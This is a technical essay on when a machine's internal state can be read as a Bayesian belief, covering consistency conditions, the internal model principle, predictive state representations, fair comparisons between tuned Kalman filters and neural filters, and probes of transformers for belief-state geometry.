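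On the left, the machine updates its state and the observer then looks up the belief for the new state. On the right, the observer looks up the belief for the old state and updates it by Bayes' rule. The interpretation is consistent if the two resulting beliefs match for every state and every input that has nonzero probability under the old belief. Bayes' rule is undefined for an input with probability zero, so the condition allows any new belief in that case.

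### A counter with many readings

One of their examples is a machine that watches coin flips and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. Suppose an observer decides that the hidden variable is which of two coins is being flipped, one with probability $p$ of heads and the other with probability $1-p$. If the coins are equally likely at a count of zero, then at a count of $c$

$$\frac{P(\text{heads-favouring coin})}{P(\text{tails-favouring coin})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{c}$$

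Each head multiplies the odds by $p/(1-p)$ and each tail divides them by the same factor, as Bayes' rule requires. With biases of 2/3 and 1/3, a count of 2 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80% confidence in the heads-favouring coin. With biases of 0.9 and 0.1, the odds are 81 to 1, or 98.8%. Virgo and colleagues use 3/4 and 1/4, which gives 90%, and the condition holds for all three pairs of biases.

| Biases of the two coins | Confidence at a count of 2 | Confidence after one more head | Probability of heads next, at a count of 2 |
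|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2/3 and 1/3 | 80% | 88.9% | 60% |
| 3/4 and 1/4 | 90% | 96.4% | 70% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 98.8% | 99.9% | 89% |

The counter's internal dynamics therefore don't determine how confident a belief the count represents, but they do rule out some interpretations. For example, the count can't represent a belief spread over every possible bias from 0 to 1. A head followed by a tail returns the count to its starting value, so the belief must return to its starting point too. But under that model, one head and one tail are evidence that the coin is not strongly biased, so the belief should narrow. A machine that stores the totals of heads and tails separately can represent such a belief. Its state can still be interpreted as a belief about which of two coins is being tossed, because the difference can be computed from the totals.

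The random-walk filter allows the same freedom, because its estimates stay the same if the designer multiplies both noise variances by ten. Once the filter has settled, it needs to store only its current estimate. We can interpret that number as the centre of a bell curve with variance 1 or variance 10. Both interpretations are consistent, although at most one is calibrated. So if a network's state contains a good estimate but the network outputs no uncertainty, we can't tell from its update rule alone whether it is overconfident.

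### False beliefs and empty ones

The consistency condition doesn't involve the real environment, so a consistent belief may be false. If the counter's input is 100 flips of a fair coin, heads and tails differ by at least 10 in about 37% of runs. In those runs, the odds on the 2/3 reading are at least 1,024 to 1 in favour of one of two coins, neither of which is the real one. If the flips strictly alternate instead, the count moves between two neighbouring values. The next flip is then perfectly predictable, but the belief never reflects this because flips are independent under the model.

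A trivial interpretation assigns the same belief to every state. Every machine has one, and the first row of the table gives an example, which interprets the counter using two fair coins. A machine with discrete states has only trivial interpretations if, whatever the input, it has some chance of jumping from any state to any other. Bayes' rule gives a single new belief for a given old belief and input, but the machine could land in any state, so the interpretation must assign that same belief to every state.

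If a fault could set the counter to any whole number at random, only trivial interpretations would be possible, no matter how rare the fault. This holds even at one fault in a billion flips, when the counter would behave almost exactly like a reliable one. Even a reliable counter fails the test for the 2/3 and 1/3 coins if it has a largest value, because at that value another head should double the odds but leaves the count unchanged. The exact condition is therefore too strict for most physical devices, and probably for most trained networks. Virgo and colleagues expect that a similar condition could be written for approximate inference, but they do not supply one.

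### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a different argument for attributing models to machines. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued that anything that regulates a system well has to be a model of it. The internal model principle, a family of more precise results, states that under suitable assumptions, a controller that can counteract a class of disturbances contains a model of whatever produces them. For example, a device that cancels a steady hum has to keep generating a matching hum after the error reaches zero, so it needs something inside it that oscillates at the hum's frequency.

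In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) ask whether the principle's internal model is the kind of model a Bayesian would recognise. The principle assumes that the controller observes the whole state of the equipment it controls, that the system eventually reaches its target states from any starting point and stays there, and that the controller then runs without using its inputs. They call the last assumption strong, because a controller that faces continuing noise has to keep reacting. These assumptions yield a model of the whole system, including the controller itself. To get a model of the environment alone, the classical version also assumes that each environment state occurs with exactly one state of the whole system, which Baltieri and colleagues find hard to justify in practice.

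In these results, a model is a map from the states of the larger system to the states of the controller that remains correct as both advance. Suppose an environment repeats every 12 steps and a controller cycles through four states. The controller is in state 1 at steps 1, 5 and 9, in state 2 at steps 2, 6 and 10, and so on. Reading the map backwards gives the possible environment steps for each controller state, so state 1 can be interpreted as the belief that the environment is at step 1, 5 or 9. Baltieri and colleagues prove that reading a model backwards always gives a consistent interpretation, in a version of Bayesian filtering that lists what is possible without assigning probabilities.

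The resulting filter is very limited because its beliefs change in the same way regardless of the observation, and different beliefs never overlap. In a Kalman filter, each reading shifts the belief, and neighbouring beliefs overlap almost entirely. The internal model principle therefore supports attributing something like a rollout to the controller, with a predict step but no useful correct step.

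Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop nearly all the assumptions. They count an agent as a good regulator if the agent and environment, once in some set of acceptable joint states, never leave it. Each agent state then corresponds to the environment states that accompany it in that set. Treated as beliefs, these sets of environment states update consistently, as long as a new belief is allowed to include more possibilities than the evidence leaves open, but never fewer.

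The theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its attributed belief about the door never changes. The paper contrasts it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. A consistent interpretation is therefore weak evidence that a machine tracks its environment. How the attributed belief varies with the machine's state and inputs matters much more.

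### State as a set of predictions

Predictive state representations define the state entirely by predictions of observations, so one does not have to choose a hidden variable (Littman, Sutton and Singh, *Predictive Representations of State*, 2001). A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if one takes those actions. The state is a list of predictions for a few chosen tests, from which one can compute the prediction for any other test. The list is therefore a sufficient statistic, like a belief state.

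Their example has five positions in a row. The "float" action moves the system one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the far right. The observation is always 0, except that a reset gives 1 if the system was already at the far right. After a reset, the chance that another reset would give 1 is 100%. It drops to 50% after one or two floats and 37.5% after three or four, and eventually approaches 20%. No fixed window of recent observations is enough, because a long run of floats can push the last reset out of the window. But two predictions are enough: the chance that a reset now would give 1, and the chance that it would do so after one more float. Together they determine every later prediction, without any mention of positions. (Updating just two predictions requires a nonlinear rule. With linear rules, the example takes five.)

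Littman and colleagues prove that the linear version needs no more tests than the smallest equivalent hidden-state model has states. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, add that some systems have a predictive state of only three numbers but no finite hidden-state model. Predictive models may use negative weights in their update rules, while hidden-state models must use non-negative probabilities.

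The strongest argument for this approach is that every number in the state has a meaning that observations can test. To check a prediction of 60%, one repeats the test many times after equivalent histories and counts how often it succeeds. There are no hidden coordinates to choose, because the tests define what each number means. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) states that if the expected outcomes of all possible tests are known, then everything about the system's state is known.

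An internal state can predict every future observation without recording a quantity the sensors don't reveal. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, picks up a load at one end and drops it at the other. It observes only whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or in between. The five positions and two load conditions make ten hidden states. But carrying a load never affects what the agent will observe, so the predictive state merges each loaded state with its unloaded counterpart and has only five numbers.

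The agent is loaded if it has visited the loading end more recently than the unloading end, so its history determines whether it is loaded. A filter with the full model would keep track of this, but the predictive state discards it, even though the reward depends on it. When Baisero and Amato fitted the rewards as closely as possible with a linear function of the predictive state, the best plan changed from shuttling back and forth to staying at one end. That plan earned an average of 0.6, compared with 4.5 for the correct plan and 1.2 for random actions. Of 63 test problems, mostly standard ones, 8 had rewards that a linear function of the predictive state could not represent exactly.

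The remedy is to add predictions of the reward to the state, which restored the best plan in all six of the affected problems that could be solved in reasonable time. But it works because someone has specified which hidden states earn a reward. If the user also wanted to know the colour of the load, and colour affected neither observations nor rewards, the extended state would omit that too. Likewise, a predictive state for the cart with only a speedometer would omit the cart's position. Defenders of predictive states can reply that a quantity with no effect on any test makes no difference to the system. That is true for tests that use the system's own sensors, but the cart's owner can still measure its position with a tape measure.

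Many hidden quantities affect the tests. An object's mass changes how far it moves when pushed, so predictions about pushes contain information about its mass. Converting those predictions to a mass in kilograms still requires a physical model, and learning to make them requires data in which somebody pushed the object. Kim notes that a model trained only to predict what it passively observes may learn correlations without learning what would happen under other actions.

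### What can narrow the interpretations

A model's outputs are the most direct way to choose among interpretations. If the counter displays its probability that the next flip will be heads, a display of 60% at a count of 2 fits the 2/3 interpretation and rules out the 0.9 interpretation, which requires 89%. Likewise, if a settled random-walk filter outputs a variance for its next measurement, that variance fixes the scale of its noise. A network that outputs only a single best guess narrows the possible interpretations much less.

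A system's actions usually provide less information about its beliefs than stated probabilities do. If the counter could only place even-money bets, betting on heads whenever the count was positive would be the right choice under both readings. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) study which combinations of beliefs and goals would make a system's behaviour optimal, given an observer who knows how it would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. Even with this knowledge, many combinations usually remain possible.

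The beliefs that fit a system may even depend on its goal. A castaway who wants at least one ship to see his signals, but can never tell whether one has, does best by acting as if none has. If a ship has already seen them, the goal is achieved and further signals make no difference. In McGregor and colleagues' framework, an observer can therefore always attribute beliefs that assume past failure, even when nothing the system sensed supports that assumption.

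Training data can further narrow the choice of interpretation. Suppose the counter always watched coins drawn from a bag containing equal numbers of 2/3 and 1/3 coins. Across many such coins, a count of 2 would come from a 2/3 coin 80% of the time, so only the 80% reading would be calibrated. In a footnote, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor allow that a designer's intention or natural selection might similarly single out an interpretation. For a learned model, the training environment is a better standard than its current environment. If we chose a new interpretation whenever the bag changed, we could never say that the counter's beliefs had become false. Experiments on transformers rely on the same idea when they train a network on a known process and compare its internal state with the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives for that process.

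Even perfect knowledge of the training data and the model's forecasts allows more than one interpretation of the model's internal state. It does not determine the choice of hidden coordinates or any quantity that never affects the data, such as the starting position of the speedometer cart. Training also provides little information about internal states that the model never reached during training.

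Two interpretations can also give the same forecasts but differ about what is uncertain. On the 2/3 reading, the probability of heads is 50% at a count of 0, about 56% at 1 and 60% at 2. Suppose instead that the coin has a memory, and its chance of heads changes with the count in exactly this way. Every sequence of flips has the same probability under both models, and the counter is a consistent reasoner under both. A count of 2 means 80% confidence that the coin has a fixed bias of 2/3 under the first model, but complete certainty about the coin's current condition under the second, where all the remaining uncertainty is chance. No number of flips can distinguish the two models, but examining how the coin is made might.

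## Comparing classical filters with learned ones

Many papers report that a neural network tracked some hidden quantity more accurately than a Kalman filter. The researchers have often trained the network to minimise the error but set up the Kalman filter in some other way. This difference alone can make the network more accurate, even if it has learned nothing that a linear filter can't represent.

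### A radar tracker that lost its advantage

Greenberg and colleagues ran into this themselves when tracking simulated targets with a Doppler radar, which measures a target's distance, its direction (as two angles) and how fast it is approaching or receding. The hidden state was the target's position and velocity in three dimensions, and they aimed to minimise the mean squared error of the position. The targets turned and changed speed, but the Kalman filter's model assumed a constant velocity.

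Their neural filter kept the predict and correct steps but added two LSTMs, recurrent networks that carry a memory from one step to the next. One predicted the target's acceleration and the process noise $Q$, and the other predicted the measurement noise $R$. The researchers trained both networks to reduce the position error. For the Kalman filter, they estimated $Q$ and $R$ by the standard method, using the true states stored by the simulator. They set $Q$ to the covariance of the differences between the true states and the constant-velocity predictions, and $R$ to the covariance of the differences between the readings and the true states.

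The neural filter had the smaller errors. The researchers then noticed that the two filters differed in training as well as in architecture, so they built a third. It used exactly the Kalman filter's equations, but gradient descent chose $Q$ and $R$ to minimise the position error. (An ordinary gradient step could produce an impossible covariance matrix, such as one with a negative variance. They avoided this by writing each matrix as $LL^\top$, where $L$ is lower-triangular with a positive diagonal, and training the entries of $L$.)

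This optimised Kalman filter outperformed the neural filter, both for targets that turned and for targets that only changed speed. It also did better when the test targets accelerated about half or twice as hard as those in training. For this problem, the neural filter's whole advantage over the standard Kalman filter had come from training.

Greenberg and colleagues then compared estimated noise with trained noise for five kinds of target motion and four versions of the Kalman filter. Trained noise did better in all 20 cases. The table gives the mean squared errors for the most realistic motion, in which targets both turn and change speed. "Radar coordinates" means that $R$ describes errors in distance and angle, which is how the simulated radar produces them.

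| Filter | Noise estimated | Noise trained |
|---|---|---|
| Kalman, noise in map coordinates | 125.9 | 118.8 |
| Kalman, noise in radar coordinates | 145.6 | 117.9 |
| Extended Kalman, noise in map coordinates | 135.8 | 121.9 |
| Extended Kalman, noise in radar coordinates | 149.3 | 120.0 |

A network with an error of 125 would beat every filter in the first column but lose to every filter in the second. Training also made the choice of filter matter much less, which helps because the best choice was hard to guess. For example, describing the noise in the coordinates where it is independent made the untrained filters worse. Better noise estimates would not have closed the gap either, since giving the second filter the radar's exact noise covariance reduced its error only to 139.3.

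They found the same flaw in ten earlier studies, on subjects including indoor navigation and battery charge. Three studies estimated the Kalman filter's noise settings, three tuned them by rules of thumb, and three didn't explain how they set them. The tenth discussed how sensitive the filter was to these settings but trained only the network. The networks may still have been better, but the experiments can't show that.

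A neural network can sometimes beat even an optimised Kalman filter. In *Using Kalman Filter The Right Way*, Greenberg, Mannor and Yannay (2021) tested a neural variant of the filter that predicts the observation matrix $H$ at every step. Its position error was lower than the optimised Kalman filter's on targets that changed speed without turning. On targets that turned, its error was higher, especially when they accelerated less than those in training. The neural variant also assigned very low probabilities to the true states, so its lower position error came with poor uncertainty estimates.

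One of the ten studies introduced KalmanNet, a well-known hybrid of a Kalman filter and a neural network. *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based State Estimation* (2024) compared it with an interacting multiple model filter, which runs several Kalman filters, each with its own model of how a target might move, and weights them by how well they predict the readings. The classical filter performed better in the comparison, which covered raw errors, errors normalised by the stated uncertainty, and the uncertainty itself, so the researchers judged KalmanNet too unreliable for safety-critical uses. A single comparison can't settle which method is better, particularly as a designer has to tell the multiple-model filter which motions to expect.

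### The trained covariances are no longer noise estimates

$Q$ and $R$ are defined as the covariances of the random disturbances and the sensor errors, but once gradient descent has tuned them, they are the values that gave the smallest position error. In the 2021 paper, Greenberg and colleagues treat them as model parameters to optimise against the tracking errors rather than as estimates of the noise. They explain that violating the filter's assumptions changes the effective noise, which can then differ from the sensor's own noise.

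For example, to predict a Doppler measurement of how fast a target is approaching, the filter needs the target's direction, which it can estimate only roughly. Suppose a target 1,000 metres away moves sideways at 200 metres per second, and the filter's position estimate is off by 100 metres across the line of sight. This makes the direction wrong by about 0.1 radians and the predicted approach speed wrong by about 20 metres per second. If the Doppler sensor's own error is only 5 metres per second, a filter with the correct $R$ gives the measurement far too much weight.

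Greenberg and colleagues simulated a simplified version in which targets never turned or changed speed, leaving this as the only departure from the Kalman filter's assumptions. Training raised the filter's Doppler noise parameter by a factor of about 13 relative to its position noise parameter, and the mean squared error fell from 152 to 84. The trained value is useful, but it would mislead an engineer who used it to judge the sensor's accuracy.

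Disturbances that persist over time have a similar effect. Suppose the earlier random walk still has a process variance of 1 and a measurement variance of 2, but successive steps have a correlation of 0.8 that decays geometrically over longer gaps, roughly as when a target holds a turn. Estimating the noise from the true states still gives variances of 1 and 2, so the gain is still 0.5, and the mean squared error is about 1.44. A gain of 0.64 would reduce the error to about 1.21. A trained filter could get that gain by setting the process variance to about 2.3 instead of the true value of 1, which compensates for its false assumption that the steps are independent.

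The trained filter could equally leave the process variance at 1 and lower the measurement variance to about 0.88. The estimates would be identical because the gain depends only on the ratio of the two variances. But the first filter computes an error variance of 1.28 and the second computes 0.56, when the true figure is 1.21. Training on squared error gives no reason to prefer the first. The simplified radar problem had the same ambiguity. The trained position variances were about a third of their true values, and when the researchers multiplied the whole matrix by three, the errors were indistinguishable from the earlier ones.

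Greenberg and colleagues offer a second theoretical example that I think fails on inspection, so it should carry no weight here.

In this example, a sensor errs only in distance, and the proof concludes that the best setting of $R$ is smaller than the average covariance of the errors. But the proof treats the size of the innovation as unrelated to the target's direction, even though all the error lies along the line of sight. Because the errors at different steps are uncorrelated, the classical theorem for linear filters applies, and the average covariance is already the best setting. With a predicted variance of 1 on each axis and a distance variance of 2, the average covariance gives a total squared error of 1 after one reading, while the proof's setting gives 1.11. In the simulation of a car with a lidar sensor, training lowered $R$ and reduced the error by 10%. The car's turns are a more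 likely explanation for this than the proof's argument, since they are persistent disturbances of the kind just described.

The state variables keep their meanings after training. The filter's first three numbers are still a position and the next three a velocity, because training did not change the designer's $F$.

### Building a filter into a network

Other researchers put a filter inside a network, so that the network learns the model and the filter's equations update the belief. The deep Kalman filters that Krishnan and colleagues introduced in 2015 were an early attempt, though they kept little of Kalman's method. *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2024) explains that a neural network modelled how the state changes, and training fitted an approximation to the belief. Later models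 kept the latent dynamics linear, at least locally, and used an encoder to handle the nonlinearity. The Kalman equations then apply exactly, and Luis and colleagues report that this worked better than richer dynamics with poor approximate inference.

*KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2022) is meant for systems whose dynamics a designer knows only partly. The designer supplies the rules for change and observation, and a recurrent network computes the gain. The update still adds the gain times the innovation to the prediction, so the state keeps its physical meaning. The uncertainty is harder to recover because the gain alone does not determine it. In the random walk, a gain of 0.5 is compatible with an error variance of 1 or of 10. If the designer also knows that the measurement variance is 2, multiplying it by the gain gives an error variance of 1, which is correct only if the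 learned gain is optimal.

Luis and colleagues use a Kalman filter as a layer in a reinforcement-learning agent. The layer computes the exact mean and variance of a linear-Gaussian latent state, using a model trained only to earn more reward. The researchers compared it with recurrent networks, transformers and state-space layers that do not track uncertainty. They put each into the same agent and controlled for parameter count, training procedure and settings. The Kalman layer did best on tasks where the agent had to account for its uncertainty. In one of these tasks, a simplified chatbot had to decide whether to ask the user another question or recommend a restaurant immediately.

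The agents differed in little else, so this is good evidence that the filter's equations help. It is much weaker evidence that the variances are correct. If an agent does best by asking three questions, it earns the same reward whether its stated uncertainty is right or just large enough to prompt a third question.

Becker, Freymuth and Neumann (2024), in *KalMamba*, combine a Kalman filter with Mamba, a network that processes long sequences efficiently. An encoder turns each camera image or sensor reading into a list of latent measurements, with a noise variance for each. Mamba reads the past observations and actions and produces the coefficients of a linear model for the next step:

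$$z_{t+1} = A_t z_t + b_t + \text{noise}$$

A Kalman filter uses these coefficients to compute the belief about $z_t$. During training, a smoother also uses later observations, but the agent acts only on the filtered belief.

Becker and colleagues tested the system on simulated control tasks, where it earned about as much reward as two strong alternatives but was faster. One of the alternatives was the kind of recurrent state-space model that Dreamer uses. The filter's updates can be grouped in any way without changing the result, so a graphics processor can combine them in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. With enough parallel hardware, a record of 1,024 steps needs about 10 such rounds instead of 1,024 successive updates.

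### Exact beliefs about learned variables

A network with a Kalman filter inside it does not necessarily hold a belief about the world. The filter guarantees that if the learned model were the true one, the mean and variance would be the correct belief about the model's latent variables. In the terms of the previous section, the designer has built in a consistent interpretation. But training determines what those variables are, and the filter does not guarantee any particular relation between them and positions or masses.

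A Kalman filter for the cart on its rail infers velocity from position readings through the correlation between position and velocity in its belief. In KalMamba, $A_t$ and the noise covariances are all diagonal, and each latent measurement concerns a single latent variable. If the starting covariance is also diagonal, the belief never contains a correlation between two latent variables, and the system in effect runs a separate filter for each one. KalMamba's filter therefore can't infer velocity as the cart's filter does, so if the system represents the velocity, the encoder or Mamba must have computed it.

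Mamba could, for example, estimate the velocity from past images and put the resulting movement into $b_t$. The latent state would then need to hold only the position. The forecasts might be excellent, but the belief would contain no variable for velocity and no uncertainty about it, because the filter treats $b_t$ as known. Becker and colleagues recognise that information can bypass the latent state. To discourage this, they force Mamba's output through a vector the same size as the latent state and add a training penalty that pulls that vector towards the filter's mean, but the bypass remains possible.

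Particle filters with learned models, such as Röstel and Bäuml's, raise the same issue. If the learned models are wrong, adding particles to a standard particle filter only brings its estimate closer to the wrong belief.

Errors in a learned sensor model can be particularly damaging because the model sets the particles' weights. Suppose a network extracts four features from an image and multiplies their likelihoods together as if they were independent, although all four carry the same information. The filter then counts one reading four times. If the predicted variance and the measurement variance are both 2, the correct error variance after the reading is 1. Counting the reading four times has the same effect as lowering the measurement variance to 0.5, so the filter reports an error variance of 0.4 while its actual mean squared error rises to 1.36. An evaluation that measured only the error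 would show a moderately worse filter, but would miss that the filter understates its error variance by a factor of more than three.

Training on true states can do much to connect a learned model's output to the exact belief. Suppose a simulator provides the cart's true position and a network learns to predict it with the smallest squared error. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction approaches the average position given the readings, which is the mean of the exact belief, whatever the latent variables look like. If the network also outputs a variance, and training rewards it for assigning high probability to the true position, that output likewise comes to estimate the variance of the exact belief.

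This gives meaning to the outputs in situations like those in training, but not to the rest of the latent state, and it covers only quantities that somebody recorded. Known physics can also give meaning to a quantity that nobody recorded. A filter trained only on position errors still has a velocity in its state if the designer has fixed the rule that position changes by velocity times elapsed time. But a fixed rule can be wrong, and training then adjusts the other parameters to compensate, as it did with the noise covariances in the radar study.

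### Rules for a fair comparison

Both methods need equal tuning, with the same training data, the same objective and a similar effort to find good settings. Greenberg and colleagues trained their Kalman filters in a few minutes per scenario on eight processor cores, so computing time is rarely a good reason to skip this step. A shortage of data is rarely a good reason either, since training beat noise estimation with as few as 20 example trajectories. More data sometimes made the noise-estimation method *less* accurate, because it was converging on the wrong values. Partial tuning helps but can achieve less than full training. In the scenario with turns, training only the diagonal entries of $Q$ and $R$ reduced the error from 125.9 to 121.1, about two-thirds of the improvement from full training.

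The methods should also have equal information, which is harder to arrange. A network trained on true positions has an advantage over a Kalman filter whose designer had only sensor readings, while a filter with the correct equations of motion has an advantage over a network that must learn them. Sometimes researchers make the comparison unequal on purpose, to see how closely a network can approach a filter that uses the true model. To support a claim about architecture, though, a designer who knows that targets keep turning once they start should build that knowledge into both methods. Both methods should also estimate each state from the same readings, with none taken after the time being estimated.

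A third requirement is a calibration score beside the error. The radar study used the negative log-likelihood, which penalises a filter for assigning a low probability to the true state. For a single Gaussian estimate with error $e$ and stated variance $P$, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{e^2}{P} + \log 2\pi P\right)$$

The first term penalizes overconfidence, and the second penalizes needlessly wide distributions. For the random walk with correlated steps, a trained filter with a mean squared error of 1.21 scores about 1.5 on average if it outputs a variance of 1.28, and about 1.7 if it outputs 0.56. With the same estimates but a variance of 0.0128, a hundred times too small, it would score about 46.

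On targets that turned, the optimised Kalman filter scored best of the filters tested. The original neural filter and the variant that predicted $H$ scored orders of magnitude worse, even though their position errors were lower than the standard Kalman filter's. This may be partly because all the filters in that test learned from squared error alone. The researchers suggest that training on the likelihood as well might help the networks.

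Poor likelihoods can make a radar that follows several targets at once assign readings to the wrong target. The system assigns each new reading by computing how probable it is under each tracker's forecast. A tracker with accurate positions but badly wrong variances can therefore lose its target's readings to a neighbouring target's tracker.

The likelihood score mixes accuracy with calibration, and a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Reporting how often the 95% intervals contain the true state, or the normalised estimation error squared, helps to distinguish an inaccurate filter with well-calibrated uncertainty from an accurate but overconfident one.

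## Networks tested against a known filter

When researchers generate data from a known process, they can compute or approximate the correct belief at every step and compare a network with it. Such a comparison can support three claims, none of which implies the others: that some setting of a network's weights would implement a filter, that a trained network's predictions match a filter's, or that its internal state encodes the filter's belief.

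Most of these experiments use transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A recurrent network updates a running summary at each step, much as a filter does. A transformer instead computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the record. In each layer, an operation called attention takes a weighted average of information from a position and earlier ones, then adds it to that position's activations. A transformer has no single running summary, so it isn't obvious where it would store a belief.

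### A Kalman filter built by hand

Goel and Bartlett (2023), in *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?*, chose the weights of a one-layer transformer themselves so that it would approximate a Kalman filter with a constant gain. Its input is the last $N$ readings, each paired with the transformer's own estimate of the state at that step. For each pair, it computes the estimate that the Kalman filter would make next:

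$$\tilde{x}_i = F\hat{x}_{i-1} + L\,(y_{i-1} - H\hat{x}_{i-1})$$

Here $L$ is the Kalman gain with one step of the dynamics already applied. The newest pair gives the estimate that is wanted, $\tilde{x}_t$, and the older pairs give outdated ones. Attention can't simply select the newest, because it always averages, so the construction weights each candidate in proportion to

$$\exp\left(-\beta\,\|\tilde{x}_i - \tilde{x}_t\|^2\right)$$

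An outdated candidate far from the newest one gets almost no weight, and one close to it adds little error. A larger $\beta$ reduces the error further.

The transformer reuses its own estimates, so errors carry over to later steps. But the Kalman update shrinks old errors, and Goel and Bartlett prove that the total error can be kept below any chosen limit at every step. In the random walk with a gain of 0.5, half of an old error remains after each step. With $N = 2$, a $\beta$ of about 294 is enough to keep the transformer's estimate within 0.1 of the Kalman filter's at every step.

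This shows that attention's nonlinearity doesn't have to make the two sets of estimates diverge. But Goel and Bartlett put the system's matrices and the Kalman gain into the weights, so the transformer didn't have to learn them, which is the hard part of the problem. They leave open whether gradient descent would find such weights, and how well a trained transformer would do on new data. A transformer trained to predict readings also doesn't normally receive its own past state estimates as input, so even if it predicted as well as a Kalman filter, it would probably compute its predictions differently.

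### Matching the filter's predictions

In *Transformers as Implicit State Estimators*, Akram and Vikalo (2024) trained a transformer on randomly generated linear systems with eight hidden variables. Each training example had a new transition matrix and new noise covariances. The measurement vector, which sets which combination of hidden variables the sensor reads, changed at every step. The transformer received these parameters and a record of up to 40 steps, and learned to predict the next reading. Its weights stayed fixed during testing, so it had to adapt to each new system from the input alone.

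To find out which method the transformer resembled, they used the mean squared prediction difference (MSPD), the average squared gap between two methods' predictions of the same reading:

$$\text{MSPD}(a, m) = E\,(a - m)^2$$

If $m$ is the prediction of an exact Kalman filter and $a$ that of a network with no extra information, then

$$E\,(y - a)^2 = E\,(y - m)^2 + E\,(m - a)^2$$

because the filter's error is uncorrelated with anything computed from the past. The MSPD from an exact filter is therefore just the network's excess error. Any method that predicts nearly optimally must match the Kalman filter closely, whether it updates an estimate step by step or recomputes everything from the full record, so a match in outputs doesn't reveal the algorithm.

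When the researchers gave the transformer all the parameters, its predictions approached the Kalman filter's as the record grew longer. When they generated only stable systems, its predictions from short records were closest to those of stochastic gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent updates its last estimate by adding a fixed multiple of the innovation along the measurement vector. It is in effect a crude filter that treats the hidden state as constant, because it has no predict step.

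The changing measurement vectors make this test more informative than an ordinary forecasting test. The correct prediction is the measurement vector times the filter's estimate of the state, and the transformer receives the newest vector only after the earlier readings. If it predicts well for eight independent vectors, those eight predictions determine the whole state estimate. Its computations must therefore make that estimate available, though not necessarily as a stored list of eight numbers. The argument doesn't extend to the covariance.

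Withholding the noise covariances from the transformer hardly changed the results. Akram and Vikalo suggest that it may infer them from the record. But the noise in all the training systems came from the same narrow range, so the transformer could instead have learned typical values.

When the researchers also withheld the transition matrix, the transformer did much worse and most resembled stochastic gradient descent. With two hidden variables instead of eight, it again approached a Kalman filter that had all the parameters. An 8-by-8 transition matrix has 64 entries, compared with four in a 2-by-2 matrix, and 40 noisy readings can't determine all 64 well, even though the way the matrices were generated narrows the possibilities. The failure in eight dimensions may therefore be due as much to missing information as to the transformer. A Bayes filter that also treats the transition matrix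 as unknown would be a fairer reference.

In both cases, the transformer still received the measurement vectors, which fix the coordinates of the hidden state. It therefore had to learn how the hidden variables changed, but not which variables to use.

For nonlinear systems, the references were an extended Kalman filter and a particle filter. One test system had two hidden variables with nonlinear dynamics and a linear sensor. The table gives the MSPD after 40 steps between transformers of different depths and three other methods.

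| Layers | Extended Kalman filter | Particle filter | Stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.43 |

Deeper transformers came closer to the filters and moved away from gradient descent, but going from 8 to 16 layers brought them no closer. Increasing the width had a similar effect. In a second system, where a target turned at an unknown rate, the transformer had a lower error than both filters, so its distance from them does not measure its error there.

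Akram and Vikalo also report that a transformer can estimate the hidden state itself, with an error that approaches the Kalman filter's as the record grows. They trained this transformer on the true states, so the result shows that it can learn the calculation. Establishing whether a transformer trained only to predict readings has the same estimate in its activations still requires a probe.

### Beliefs in a triangle

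Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the belief inside the network. They generated data with a hidden Markov model, a state-space model with a finite number of hidden states. Theirs had three states and produced sequences of the letters A, B and C. At each step, the state stayed the same with probability 0.9 and moved to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The process then emitted the new state's own letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with probability 0.075.

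The Bayes filter for this process starts with equal probabilities, and after one A, the belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If a B follows, the prediction step gives (0.77, 0.11, 0.11), and the correction step changes this to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The sequence BA instead gives (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so the belief depends on the order of the letters.

Three probabilities that add up to one define a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new letter squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted one, shifted towards that letter's corner. The next letter does the same to that smaller triangle, and after many letters the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern of clusters within clusters.

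Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter without giving it the hidden states. They then fitted a linear regression from the 64 activations at the end of the last layer to the three correct probabilities. The regression's outputs formed the fractal when plotted. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02.

A regression with 64 inputs might reproduce the fractal by chance, so the paper reports several controls. The regression error fell as the network trained and its predictions improved. A regression fitted to 20% of the sequences worked about as well on the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs among the sequences made the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, even though the target points still formed the same fractal.

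These controls can't distinguish the belief from the next-letter forecast. If the current probability of the first state is $b$, the probability that the next letter is A is $0.114 + 0.659\,b$, and the same formula relates the other two letters to the other two states. The state probabilities and the letter probabilities are therefore linear functions of each other, so a network that linearly encoded only its next-letter forecast would pass the same test.

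A second process avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle can have 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit but different forecasts for later ones. Distances between the beliefs recovered from the transformer matched distances between the correct beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, but matched distances between next-bit forecasts with an $R^2$ of only 0.31. The transformer therefore represented differences between beliefs that don't affect the next-bit forecast.

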